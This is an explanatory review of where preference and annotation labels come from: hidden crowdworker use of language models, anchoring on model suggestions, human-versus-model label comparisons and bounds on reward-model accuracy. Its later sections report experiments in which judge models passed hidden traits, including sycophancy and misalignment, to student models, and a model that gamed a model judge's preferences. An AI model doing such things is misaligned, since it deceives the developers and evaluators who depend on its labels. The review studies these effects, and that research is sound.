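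Even at a low error rate, false flags can also add up for people who do many tasks. At 0.6% per submission, an honest worker who completed 500 checked studies would expect three. People with unusual habits, such as drafting answers in another program, would probably get more.

Requiring two signs of model use before accusing anyone reduces false accusations. Suppose 5% of workers use a model, and two independent detectors with the original error rates must both flag a worker. The share of flagged workers who used a model then rises from 46% to 93%, but the pair catches only 64% of model users. The actual gain would be smaller because real signs are seldom independent. For example, someone who pastes from another program has also switched windows.

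### Penalties and declared use

The argument for penalties starts from the fact that careful annotation takes effort, and the company buying the labels can't directly observe that effort or the quality of the work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues describe this as a moral-hazard problem. They don't assume bad intent, since tired or underqualified annotators also produce poor labels, but they expect annotators to drift toward low-effort answers if no one monitors them.

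*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes linking pay to performance on items with known answers. This would reward care, but an annotator could also earn full pay by copying a good model's answers. The method suits factual items better than preferences, which often have no known answer.

Honest workers have reasons to want enforcement. If copied answers earn the same as careful ones, people who do the work themselves earn less per hour than those who copy, and buyers who lose trust in a platform may take their studies elsewhere. Prolific's participant page *What are authenticity checks?* presents the checks as a way to protect honest people's access to studies.

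Wrongful penalties also harm honest workers. A rejected submission lowers a worker's approval rate and usually means losing the payment. Xu and Malkin accepted only people with rates above 98%, so two rejections in 100 tasks would have shut someone out of their study. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model use, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld pay. Many of them relied on writing style or speed to detect model use, and both can mislead.

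Prolific warns workers who are flagged and can temporarily restrict those who are flagged repeatedly. Workers can dispute a rejection, and a person reviews the case before the company puts an account on hold. The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects seem to allow dismissal without an explanation, which gives an innocent contractor much less chance to respond.

The alternative is to allow model use and ask workers to declare it. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend recording which tool a worker used, what kind of help it gave and how much the worker relied on it. Of the 120 researchers who answered their question about acceptable use, 61 described situations where some assistance would be fine, most often polishing grammar, and 14 said it was never acceptable. Allowing declared use would particularly help non-native speakers, because a ban rules out help with wording as well as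 copied opinions.

Workers and buyers may want different things from a platform that allows AI use. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) proposes one where workers and personalized AI models openly share tasks. The researchers tried it with 88 crowd workers and interviewed five workers and four social scientists. The scientists were generally skeptical about using AI in their studies, and the workers were less so. The paper also notes that capable models could reduce demand for human labor, so workers who welcome the tools could end up with less work.

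Workers who are allowed to use one AI tool may still use others. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), Prolific participants were told not to use outside models, and some versions of the task had an AI suggestion built into the page. Some participants still pasted in text that probably came from another model.

For preference labels, a buyer could allow workers to use a chatbot for translation or fact-checking but not for choosing the better response, and ask about both uses on every item. Labels made with that help would be recorded as "consulted" so that they are not mistaken for unaided ones. Buyers who need unaided labels could pay for supervised work. Xu and Malkin suggest exam-style browsers that block other programs and, as a last resort, screen recording, though recording intrudes on workers' privacy.

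Pay is the hardest part of any system that relies on workers to declare model use. If buyers pay less for assisted labels, workers have a reason to hide the assistance. If buyers pay the same for both, people who work unaided earn less per hour, and a buyer who wants unaided judgments may have to pay extra without being able to confirm that the labels are unaided.

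## Experiments on labels made with model suggestions

Even when annotators disclose that they approved a model's suggestions, their labels could reflect their own judgment or mostly the model's. Researchers can test this by comparing labels from people who saw suggestions with labels from similar people who didn't. If the labels from people who saw suggestions are closer to the model's answers, a record that a person reviewed them is weaker evidence of human judgment than it seems.

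Psychologists call this pull anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one is shown. It can affect even careful annotators, who may think hard about whether a suggestion is acceptable and still approve one they wouldn't have chosen on their own.

### A task with no single right answer

The most direct test is *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), in which 410 crowdworkers produced more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccines. For each quote, annotators ticked any of 20 themes that applied, such as family and friends influencing a health decision. Five people labeled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three ticked it.

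A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the themes that GPT-4 had picked, each in a different format:

- a line of text beginning "Suggested tags:"
- the same line beginning "Suggested tags from AI:"
- GPT-4's choices already highlighted on the form

The researchers then measured overlap, the share of GPT-4's suggested themes that the human group also chose:

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
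|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Overlap stayed within the same high range, and annotators took about as long (79 seconds per quote, compared with 78) and found the suggestions about as helpful. Highlighting the suggestions on the form produced the most unanimous labels.

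A majority vote offers little protection against the influence of suggestions, because all five people see the same one. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of ticking a theme without a suggestion. At least three of the five will then tick it 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance to 65%, at least three will tick it 76% of the time, so the vote magnifies the shift.

### Inflated scores

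Developers often use labels like these as ground truth. The usual score for this kind of task is F1, which for a single theme is

F1 = 2 × quotes that both marked / (quotes the model marked + quotes people marked)

If GPT-4 and the annotators each mark 20 quotes and have 10 in common, F1 is 0.5. A perfect match gives 1.

GPT-4 averaged 0.47 across the 20 themes when measured against the unaided labels, and 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so the increase came from the change in labels. The average for Meta's Llama 3.1 rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, when its own suggestions shaped the labels.

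This doesn't prove that the unaided labels were better, because the themes were open to interpretation and crowdworkers in a pilot agreed with each other only moderately. But GPT-4 and Llama matched each other (0.62) better than either matched the unaided crowd, so the two models may apply the themes in a similar way that differs from most people's.

The difference can change what a health department concludes about its residents from a study. Unaided annotators found people "basing decisions on data" in 4 of the 200 quotes, the fewest of three personal motivations. With GPT-4's text suggestions, annotators found it in 19, the same number as for the wish to get back to normal.

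The suggestions did not save time either. Assisted annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 seconds for unaided annotators, although the assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions. Assisted annotators felt more confident and did no worse on questions testing basic understanding, so an ordinary quality check would not have detected a problem.

Schroeder and colleagues gave crowdworkers a deliberately ambiguous task, and they caution that specialists might be better at resisting suggestions. Choosing the better of two chatbot answers is often just as ambiguous, so model suggestions may influence preference labels in a similar way, though the experiment didn't test them.

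### Earlier evidence from linguistics

In 1993, the team building the Penn Treebank, a collection of grammatically labeled English text, compared labeling from scratch with correcting a program's labels. They concluded that correcting was faster and gave more consistent, better results. Treebank projects in German, French, Arabic and other languages adopted the correction method.

Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, tested it again with two parsers, programs that work out which word in a sentence depends on which. Five MIT students with months of training labeled 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student wrote the labels from scratch and another reviewed them, while two more each corrected the output of one parser. Reviewers didn't know whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting. This gave three sets of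 ground truth, and each parser's score depended on which one the researchers used:

| Parser | Labels that began with a person | Labels that began with its own output | Labels that began with the other parser's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.3% | 89.2% | 84.4% |
| RBG | 82.1% | 87.9% | 84.9% |

The parsers were equally good on the human-based labels, but each beat the other on labels corrected from its own output. Each also scored higher on labels corrected from the other's output than on the human-based labels, since the two parsers make some of the same choices. A team that used one parser to prepare its ground truth and then compared several would therefore overrate that parser most and the others to a lesser degree.

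To compare quality, a fifth student who didn't know where the labels came from ranked the versions wherever they differed. The student preferred the human-based label in 57% to 64% of cases. This rose to 74% to 85% where a reviewer had approved a label that only one parser proposed. Where both parsers had proposed the approved label, the student's preferences were split almost evenly. Disagreement from a second program is therefore a useful warning that an approved label may be wrong.

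A later treebank study, *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), had more favorable results. Annotating from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a parser's output. Annotators who corrected the output agreed with each other more, and quality didn't suffer. The paper attributes the extra agreement to the parser's influence on the annotators, so it isn't independent evidence that the labels are right.

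Labels made with and without model suggestions can also be equally accurate but contain different kinds of error. According to Fort and Sagot (2010), errors in pre-annotated data are more systematic than those people make without suggestions. A model trained on the labels is more likely to learn systematic errors than random ones.

### When a suggestion corrects people

The main reply to these findings is that labels can become more accurate when they move toward the model's suggestions. This argument is strong when a task has a right answer. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a randomized trial in which 17 clinical research staff searched patients' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. With AI assistance, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242, accuracy improved and annotators agreed more. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026),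 a multilingual dataset about speakers' attributes, a model correctly linked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" to a vegetarian speaker, which a human annotator had missed.

The benefit of model suggestions depends on the model being right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised human accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points, which could be chance, on those it got wrong. People also tended to choose the first of the two answers even when the second was correct.

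In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that took knowledge of the labeling rules to spot. People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors. Participants who had to enter the correct value when they rejected a suggestion made fewer corrections, which fits the idea that people avoid extra work. A bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, and neither did showing three wrong suggestions at the start. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment measures how many errors reviewers miss, not how well they would have done without them.

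Whether a diagnosis counts as right can depend on who made the ground-truth labels. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays. In the assisted session, each student recorded a diagnosis, saw the answer of a deliberately imperfect program, and then gave a final diagnosis. After seeing the program's answers, students changed 184 wrong diagnoses to right ones and 59 right ones to wrong ones, as judged by the labels in the public collection that supplied the images.

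A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the same images without seeing the original labels, and placed 23 of the 50 in an uncertain middle category. On the other 27, scored by the panel's grades, the program corrected 61 diagnoses and turned 40 correct ones wrong. Most of the original gain had come from the 23 uncertain images. The program had been trained on labels from the same collection, so it may have passed on that collection's way of settling doubtful cases, which the original scoring then rewarded. The panel members agreed poorly with one another, with a kappa of 0.18 across the five grades, so Baltay and colleagues don't say whether the original labels or the panel's grades are closer to the truth.

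### Specialists and suggestions

The clearest finding that model suggestions have little or no influence on labels comes from specialists. In *Digital Registrar* (Chow, Chang and colleagues, 2026), two pathologists extracted facts such as tumor grade from 893 cancer reports, starting from a language model's draft. They also labeled 196 of the reports without the draft. Kappa differed between the two methods by an average of only 0.015, with a median difference of zero. The answers were mostly written in the reports, which leaves less room for a suggestion to sway a reader. The pathologists also co-wrote the study and knew what it was testing. An average across many fields could hide a larger effect in a few of them.

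Experience also seems to help in judging images. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which came with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 with the false findings. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. These numbers are small and come from few readers.

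Specialist knowledge is less protective when the specialists disagree. In *Retinal lesion annotation on fundus imaging* (Lepetit-Aimon, Playout and colleagues, 2026), three senior eye specialists outlined signs of diabetic damage in 51 photographs. Their outlines had an average overlap of 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. One of them and two junior colleagues later corrected a model's outlines for 16 of the photographs, and overlap rose to 0.71. They kept over 90% of the lesions exactly as the model had drawn them. The higher overlap could mean either that the model found lesions that people miss or that the three accepted outlines none of them would have drawn.

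Professional reviewers may also improve model labels less than expected. For *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024), assessors at NIST, the US standards agency, judged how relevant passages were to search queries. In one version, they saw a model's grades and edited them. Search system evaluations based on the edited labels matched fully manual evaluations no better than those based on the unedited labels. This may be partly because the researchers had removed every passage the model judged irrelevant, so the assessors could not correct those judgments. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) warns against treating the result as proof that the assessors are unnecessary.

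### Changing what people see, and when

One way to limit anchoring is to ask for the person's own answer before showing the model's, as *WhoSaidIt* and Baltay and colleagues did. The students in the X-ray study changed only 243 of 2,550 diagnoses after seeing the program's answer, and about a third of their final answers still contradicted it. Anchoring looks much weaker there than in the theme-labeling experiment, although the tasks and models also differed.

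Another option is to show evidence without a verdict. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of assistance for people fact-checking a chatbot's sentences, and looked closely at 280 sentences on which the AI fact-checker was unsure. Where the AI was right, unaided people were correct 71% of the time. Search results and quoted evidence raised this to 79%, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised it to 86%. Where the AI was wrong, the reasoning and verdict made people significantly less accurate than they were unaided, but the evidence alone did not.

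*Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for labeling historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs so that they have no single suggestion to accept. Jain and colleagues similarly showed arguments for both verdicts. This avoided the harm when the AI was wrong but didn't help when the AI was right.

These effects can also fade with practice. In a later round, after the pool of fact-checkers had become more accurate on their own, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy.

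Time savings also vary. *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for labeling opinions in text, cut the time per example by 30.5% in a small test, from 34.8 seconds to 24.2. Suggestions probably save the most time when a label takes a lot of work to write, such as a full grammatical analysis of a sentence, and the least when the annotator only has to tick a box.

### What a record needs for these labels

The per-label record described earlier has a field for the model's name, so that developers don't test that model, or a closely related one, on labels it helped to make. Another field covers what the annotator saw. It should distinguish a verdict from evidence, because the fact-checkers responded to the two differently, and it should give the order of the suggestions if there were several. The record should also note any items that a model removed before annotation began, as happened with the search passages.

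Knowing whether an annotator changed a suggested label is useful only if you also know the annotator's own first answer. Suppose annotators review 1,000 suggestions and their final labels match the model's on 900. If their first answers had already matched on 880, the suggestions changed very little. If their first answers had matched on only 600, annotators switched to the model's label about 300 times. The final labels alone don't distinguish these cases, so the software needs to store the first answer, the suggestion and the final answer, in that order.

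If a project can't ask people for an answer before showing them the model's suggestion, it can have similar people label a random part of the data without suggestions, as the pathologists did with 196 reports. If 70% of these labels match the model's and 90% of the reviewed labels do, the suggestions raised agreement by an estimated 20 percentage points. To learn whether the suggestions made the labels more accurate, the project also needs ground truth that the model didn't influence.

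## Comparisons of human and model labels, and of models trained on them

When people and models label the same items independently, any difference between the two sets of labels reflects a difference in judgment. Researchers can also train a separate model on each set and compare the results. This second comparison matters more to developers but is harder to do fairly.

### How often people and models agree

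Human and model labels usually agree when a task has a checkable answer. In the mathematics marking by Afzal and colleagues, people and GPT-4o mini matched 91% to 95% of the time. Agreement is much lower on which of two chatbot responses is better. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) used response pairs from Arena, a public website where a user chats with two models at once and votes for the better response. A model judge voted on the same pairs and matched the user 68% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50% in both tasks, the kappas are roughly 0.86 and 0.36.

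The 68% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two users would agree, and Arena collects only one user's vote per pair. Some indirect evidence comes from Prolific, which tried to predict individual people's choices between responses and got about 34% wrong. Adding a model judge that read both responses improved accuracy by only about one percentage point. Prolific sells human data, so it has an interest in showing that people are hard to predict. Still, if its figure holds elsewhere, a judge that matches single votes 68% of the time may be close to the highest accuracy possible.

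Petrova (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, found that age was the main demographic factor in people's disagreements, and that a model's rank could shift substantially between age groups. Answers also depended on the wording of the question. People called a tie 65% of the time on qualities such as trust, ethics and safety, but only 10% of the time when choosing an overall winner.

Model judges seem to call fewer ties than people do. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four models and a group of human annotators compared a trained chatbot with its earlier version, without knowing which was which. By majority vote, the models gave the trained version 63.3% wins and 13.3% losses, and the people gave it 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses. Leaving out ties, the trained version won 83% of the models' verdicts and 85% of the people's, so the two groups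 differed mainly in how often they called a tie. The annotators were not experts and the test was small.

An agreement rate can also hide errors that all lean one way. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, labeled whether a chatbot's answer came from the passages it had been given or from memory. They changed a fact in the passages and asked again. A simple rule labeled the answer "passages" if the chatbot repeated the false fact and "memory" if it gave the original one. Three people judged 120 of the answers without seeing the rule's labels. The rule agreed with each of them 77% to 82% of the time, and they agreed with one another 75% to 81% of the time, so by the usual standard the rule was as good as another annotator.

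But on 18 of the 20 items where the rule and the majority differed, the rule chose "passages" and the people chose "memory". Coin flips would produce a split at least that lopsided about once in 2,500 tries. The researchers think the people were often wrong because they mistook a plainly false answer for the chatbot's own error. The count shows that the disagreements were systematic, but judging which side was right required knowing how the labels were made.

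### What people and 32 models preferred

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of which way such disagreements lean in preference data. Its dataset, Preference Dissection, has 5,240 Arena pairs across types of request such as coding, advice and unsafe questions. Each pair already had a user's vote. The researchers also asked 32 models to choose, showing each pair in both orders because a response's position tends to influence a model's choice.

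They then had GPT-4-Turbo rate the responses on 29 properties, such as "friendly", "lengthy" or "admits limits", and used the ratings to predict each judge's choices:

P(A is preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₉φ₂₉))

Here φ is 1 if response A shows a property more strongly than response B, −1 if B shows it more strongly, and 0 if they show it equally. The weight α measures how much the property affects the judge's choice. A weight of zero means that the property makes no difference, so each response has a 50% chance of winning.

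The clearest contrast concerned errors. The table gives the average chance that a response wins if it has fewer errors of one kind and is otherwise equal:

| Fewer errors of this kind | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |

GPT-4-Turbo favored the response with fewer severe errors by odds of about three to one, while people favored it by less than two to one. People also disliked responses that admitted a limit, especially when the question was unsafe, and liked ones that supported their own opinions. GPT-4-Turbo put more weight on clarity and harmlessness than people did. Length was among people's three favorite properties for advice, conversation and factual questions, but not among GPT-4-Turbo's for any of them. In creative writing and daily tasks,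 people and GPT-4-Turbo had the same top three.

Replacing these users' votes with GPT-4-Turbo's would therefore change what the reward model learns, arguably improving how it treats errors. The gap is also large enough to exploit. When GPT-4-Turbo was instructed to show the properties its judge liked most, its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 82% with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge. When two of the researchers judged answers to 80 questions, the same kind of instruction left the win rate at 50%.

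Models of similar size had similar preferences. The average correlation between their weights was 0.83 among the smaller models and 0.88 among the larger ones, but 0.74 between the two groups. A panel of similar-sized models may therefore supply fewer independent opinions than it has members.

The main weakness is that GPT-4-Turbo was both a judge and the source of the ratings. Its strong tendency to judge against responses with severe errors therefore partly reflects how consistent it is about what counts as an error. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the errors it had listed. The study also left out ties. Models wrote every response, so the study can't show whether a model judge favors machine-written text over human writing.

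Stanford AIMS Lab's *Preference Dissection* page has a copy of this dataset that lists 5,239 items and about 32 AI judges. The page notes that the human annotations were filtered out, so this copy can't be used to repeat the comparison with people.

### Training on medical labels

Differences between labels matter most if they carry over to the models trained on them. Hu and Sharma (2026) tested this in *Taurus* with labels of the aorta, the body's main artery, on CT scans. In the Taurus system, an automatic program outlines the aorta, and a Claude model then reviews and corrects the outline and flags cases that need a person. No person looked at the labels, so the labels Hu and Sharma call "reviewed" are unchecked on the seven-grade scale.

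They trained the same kind of image model on five sets of labels and measured its Dice overlap with human labels on scans it hadn't seen:

| Training labels | MosMedData (78 training scans) | Siriapisith (130 training scans) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.804 | 0.975 |
| Automatic | 0.507 | 0.583 |
| Automatic, then corrected by Claude | 0.522 | 0.699 |
| Automatic, without the scans Claude flagged | 0.679 | 0.555 |
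| Taurus started from the human labels | 0.723 | 0.977 |

Models trained on automatic labels performed much worse than those trained on human labels, and Claude's corrections closed only part of the gap. On the Siriapisith scans, the model trained on corrected labels did better than the one trained on uncorrected labels on 33 of the 40 test scans and worse on 3. On MosMedData, the corrections made no clear difference. Thirteen of its 78 training labels had failed because the scan files gave the wrong orientation, which could put the aorta label on the spine, and Claude's editing tools couldn't fix this.

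Removing the flagged scans raised the MosMedData average a good deal, although the result for the typical test scan hardly changed. On Siriapisith, it removed 74 of the 130 training scans and made the model worse. Model flags are therefore useful for finding gross failures, but removing flagged scans can hurt the model more through lost data than it helps by removing errors.

These results come from the first version of Taurus. On 38 mostly difficult scans, the latest version had a median score of 0.805 against the human labels, compared with 0.410 for the first. Hu and Sharma haven't yet trained models on the latest version's labels. The test also somewhat favors human training labels, because the test labels come from the same collections and follow the same drawing conventions. The last row supports this reading, since a system that started from those labels did as well as people on one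 dataset.

### Adding model labels to expert ones

A developer with a few good human labels may want to add cheap model labels to them. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, tried this with a program that reads the description of a software vulnerability and suggests which attack techniques it enables. Experts had labeled 1,207 vulnerabilities, and a large Qwen model labeled more. In an earlier test on 121 expert-labeled cases, the Qwen model's F1 against the experts was 0.39. The program scored 0.41 when trained only on expert labels.

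The researchers reached three different conclusions about the effect of adding 297 model-labeled vulnerabilities. Their main measure was the share of the experts' techniques that appeared among the program's top five suggestions. In a single run, the addition lowered this share from 0.683 to 0.633. Averaged over five runs, it raised the share from 0.641 to 0.670. When they repeated the experiment, the version with model labels scored 0.670 again, but the version without them scored 0.682.

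The fault lay in the test procedure. Each training run saved 40 versions of the program, and the researchers reported the one that did best on the test set, so every score was the highest of many noisy ones. Three identical runs gave 0.636, 0.683 and 0.685. After they moved the selection to separate data, the results were:

| Training data | Expert techniques in the top five | F1, counting rare techniques equally |
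|---|---|---|
| Expert labels only | 0.673 | 0.177 |
| Plus 297 model-labeled items | 0.655 | 0.169 |
| Plus 984 model-labeled items | 0.651 | 0.151 |

The model labels gave no reliable gain and made the program worse on rare techniques, which were the reason for adding data. But increasing the number of expert labels from 243 to 972 raised the first measure from 0.556 to 0.673. The experiment covers only one labeling model, with modest agreement, and a stronger one might do better. More broadly, a published gain or loss from model labels may be noise if it rests on one run, or even five.

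Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could run these tests because they kept the two kinds of label separate. Every model-labeled row records the model's name and its one-sentence reason for each choice.

### Human and AI feedback for chatbots

Model labels have done better in chatbot training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic first tested AI feedback in 2022. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) summarizes the best-known comparison, which Harrison Lee and colleagues published in 2024. They trained some chatbots on human preferences and others on a model's. Human evaluators had no statistically significant preference between the two on summaries or helpful conversation, but rated the chatbots trained on AI feedback more harmless. Another team found that AI feedback sometimes made answers less correct, and proposed combining it with human feedback.

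"No significant preference" means that the evaluators didn't detect an overall difference. If they penalized errors fairly lightly, like the Arena users in Preference Dissection, two chatbots could earn equal ratings while one made more mistakes. The models compared are also several generations old.

More recently, model-derived labels have beaten human ones in at least one test. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) relabeled pairs from HH-RLHF with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. When the training method was IPO, people preferred the chatbot trained on the probe's labels to one trained on 50,000 original labels in 76.2% of comparisons, though this human evaluation was small. With DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels, the original labels worked better than the probe's, which still beat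 random ones. A result for one training method may therefore not hold for another.

Some published results for models trained on human and model labels don't isolate the effect of the labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, trained LLaMA-3-8B with DPO on UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4 labels, and on Preference Dissection's human labels. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a model judge, the model's win rate rose from 3.95% to 18.19% with UltraFeedback and to 4.74% with Preference Dissection. UltraFeedback is many times larger and has different prompts and responses, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4's labels are better than people's. Lee and colleagues were studying how to select training data and don't claim that it does. A fair test would keep the prompts and responses the same and change only the labels.

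The 2025 Skywork project trained reward models on a mixture of human and model labeling. Liu and colleagues tested them on a private set of human judgments, because models or automatic rules had produced the labels in most public benchmarks. The models with 1.7 billion, 4 billion and 8 billion parameters agreed with the human judgments 71.0%, 75.6% and 81.2% of the time, respectively. These figures don't separate the effect of the labels from the effects of model size and type.

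### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these comparisons measure how well a label or a trained model does the intended task, but a labeling model may also pass on something unrelated to the task. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains more than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favorite animal.

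A preference label carries far less information than a list of numbers. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) adapted the experiment to such labels, using one copy of Qwen 2.5 7B as the student and another as a judge of number sequences. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, then tested scores. Their students wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge made to prefer one animal scored each list. Training made the high-scoring lists more likely, so the students never saw any text from the judge. A second run with a judge that preferred a different animal let the researchers separate the animal's effect from the training's other effects.

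They tried 48 combinations of student, judge, animals and type of list, and excluded two whose lists failed a validity check. In 17 of the remaining 46, the student moved toward its judge's animal, and the effect vanished when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the student's answers barely changed. But when the judges favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers instead of animals, some students' answers took on those traits.

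The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on LoRA, which saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the whole model, and that it disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on wording. After training on data from a teacher model that favored wolves, one student named wolves in 50.4% of answers, up from 8.9%, when the question came with the same background instruction used in training, but in only 12.9% without that instruction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reproduced the effect and found it stronger for politicians than for animals, but found no effect in one model, Ministral. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which used faithful paraphrases of ordinary text instead of numbers, only two of five traits passed strongly to the student.

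Filtering the data for suspicious content may not help, since the number lists contained none. Knowing which model labeled the data helps more. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and student came from different model families, so a developer could lower the risk by choosing an unrelated judge, but only if the record names the judge and the model it was built on.

An unrelated judge isn't a complete safeguard, however. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tested a method in which a model selects pairs from an existing preference dataset. The selected pairs look unrelated to any trait, but training on them made several different student models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on a random selection from the same data. The paper also describes a way to look for such effects by searching for an instruction that would explain the data,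 and the instructions it found often named the trait. This is another reason to record which model selected the items, even where people made every label.

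## What can be concluded about human preferences when label sources are unknown

Suppose a developer writes that a reward model "predicts human preferences with 75% accuracy". This figure is usually the share of response pairs in a test set for which the reward model scores the response labeled as better above the other. It therefore measures agreement with whoever or whatever made the labels. If models made some of them, part of the 75% is agreement with those models.

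### What a mixed test set can hide

Let m be the share of test labels that models made. The total is then a weighted average:

total accuracy = (1 − m) × accuracy on human labels + m × accuracy on model labels

Rearranging gives the part that the claim is about:

accuracy on human labels = (total accuracy − m × accuracy on model labels) / (1 − m)

If 40% of a test set's labels are model-generated and a reward model matches 75% of all the labels, its match rate on the human labels could be well below 75%. For example, if it matched 90% of the model-generated labels, it matched only (0.75 − 0.4 × 0.9) / 0.6, or 65%, of the human ones. Such a gap is plausible if the reward model was trained on labels from the same judge that labeled part of the test set.

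If nobody knows the accuracy on the model labels, the formula shows only that the accuracy on the human labels is between 58% and 100%. The low end, 0.35 / 0.6, assumes a perfect score on the model labels. The high end assumes 37.5% accuracy on the model labels, which keeps the average at 75%.

These limits are a case of a general result by the economists Horowitz and Manski (1992) in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*. Their method needs only an upper limit on the share of suspect data, so knowing that models made "at most 40%" of the labels gives the same range. They also address a harder question, which here is how accurate the reward model would have been if people had labeled every item. The existing labels on 40% of the items may be unrelated to what people would have chosen, so the range widens to between 35% and 100%. The two questions have different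 answers if, for example, the developer gave models the easy pairs and people the hard ones.

The ranges depend heavily on m. For a total of 75%, they are:

| Share of labels made by models | Accuracy on the human-labeled items | Accuracy if people had labeled every item |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74–79% | 70–80% |
| 10% | 72–83% | 65–85% |
| 20% | 69–94% | 55–95% |
| 40% | 58–100% | 35–100% |
| 75% | 0–100% | 0–100% |

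Undeclared model use has little effect on published accuracy when it is rare. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found on Prolific, the accuracy on human labels would be within a percentage point of the published figure. But at the rate Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, the accuracy on human labels could have any value, whatever the published figure.

Mixing human and model labels can also reverse the ranking of two reward models. Suppose reward model X matches 65% of the human labels and 97.5% of the model labels, while Y matches 75% of both. If 40% of the labels come from a model, X scores 78% and Y scores 75%, so X ranks higher even though it is ten points worse at predicting human labels.

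### Why more of the same data doesn't help

A larger test set reduces sampling error, the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible items. A score of 75% has a margin of error of about 2.7 points either way with 1,000 labels and under 0.3 with 100,000. But the range of 58% to 100% already assumes no sampling error. It comes from not knowing which labels are human, so adding a million labels from the same unknown mixture would not narrow it.

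Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a similar result for data that only models have labeled. They consider how to estimate the share of items that truly have some property when the models' errors can be related in any way. Without outside information about the models' accuracy, every share from 0% to 100% fits the data. A valid 95% confidence interval must then cover that whole range at least 90% of the time, however many items there are. Adding more models doesn't change this, because they may all make the same mistakes.

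Outside information about the judge narrows the range. Suppose a model judge prefers a new chatbot's answer on 60% of pairs, and earlier tests showed that it agrees with people at least 80% of the time when they prefer the new chatbot and at least 80% of the time when they prefer the old one. Chen and colleagues' formula then implies that people prefer the new chatbot on between 50% and 75% of pairs.

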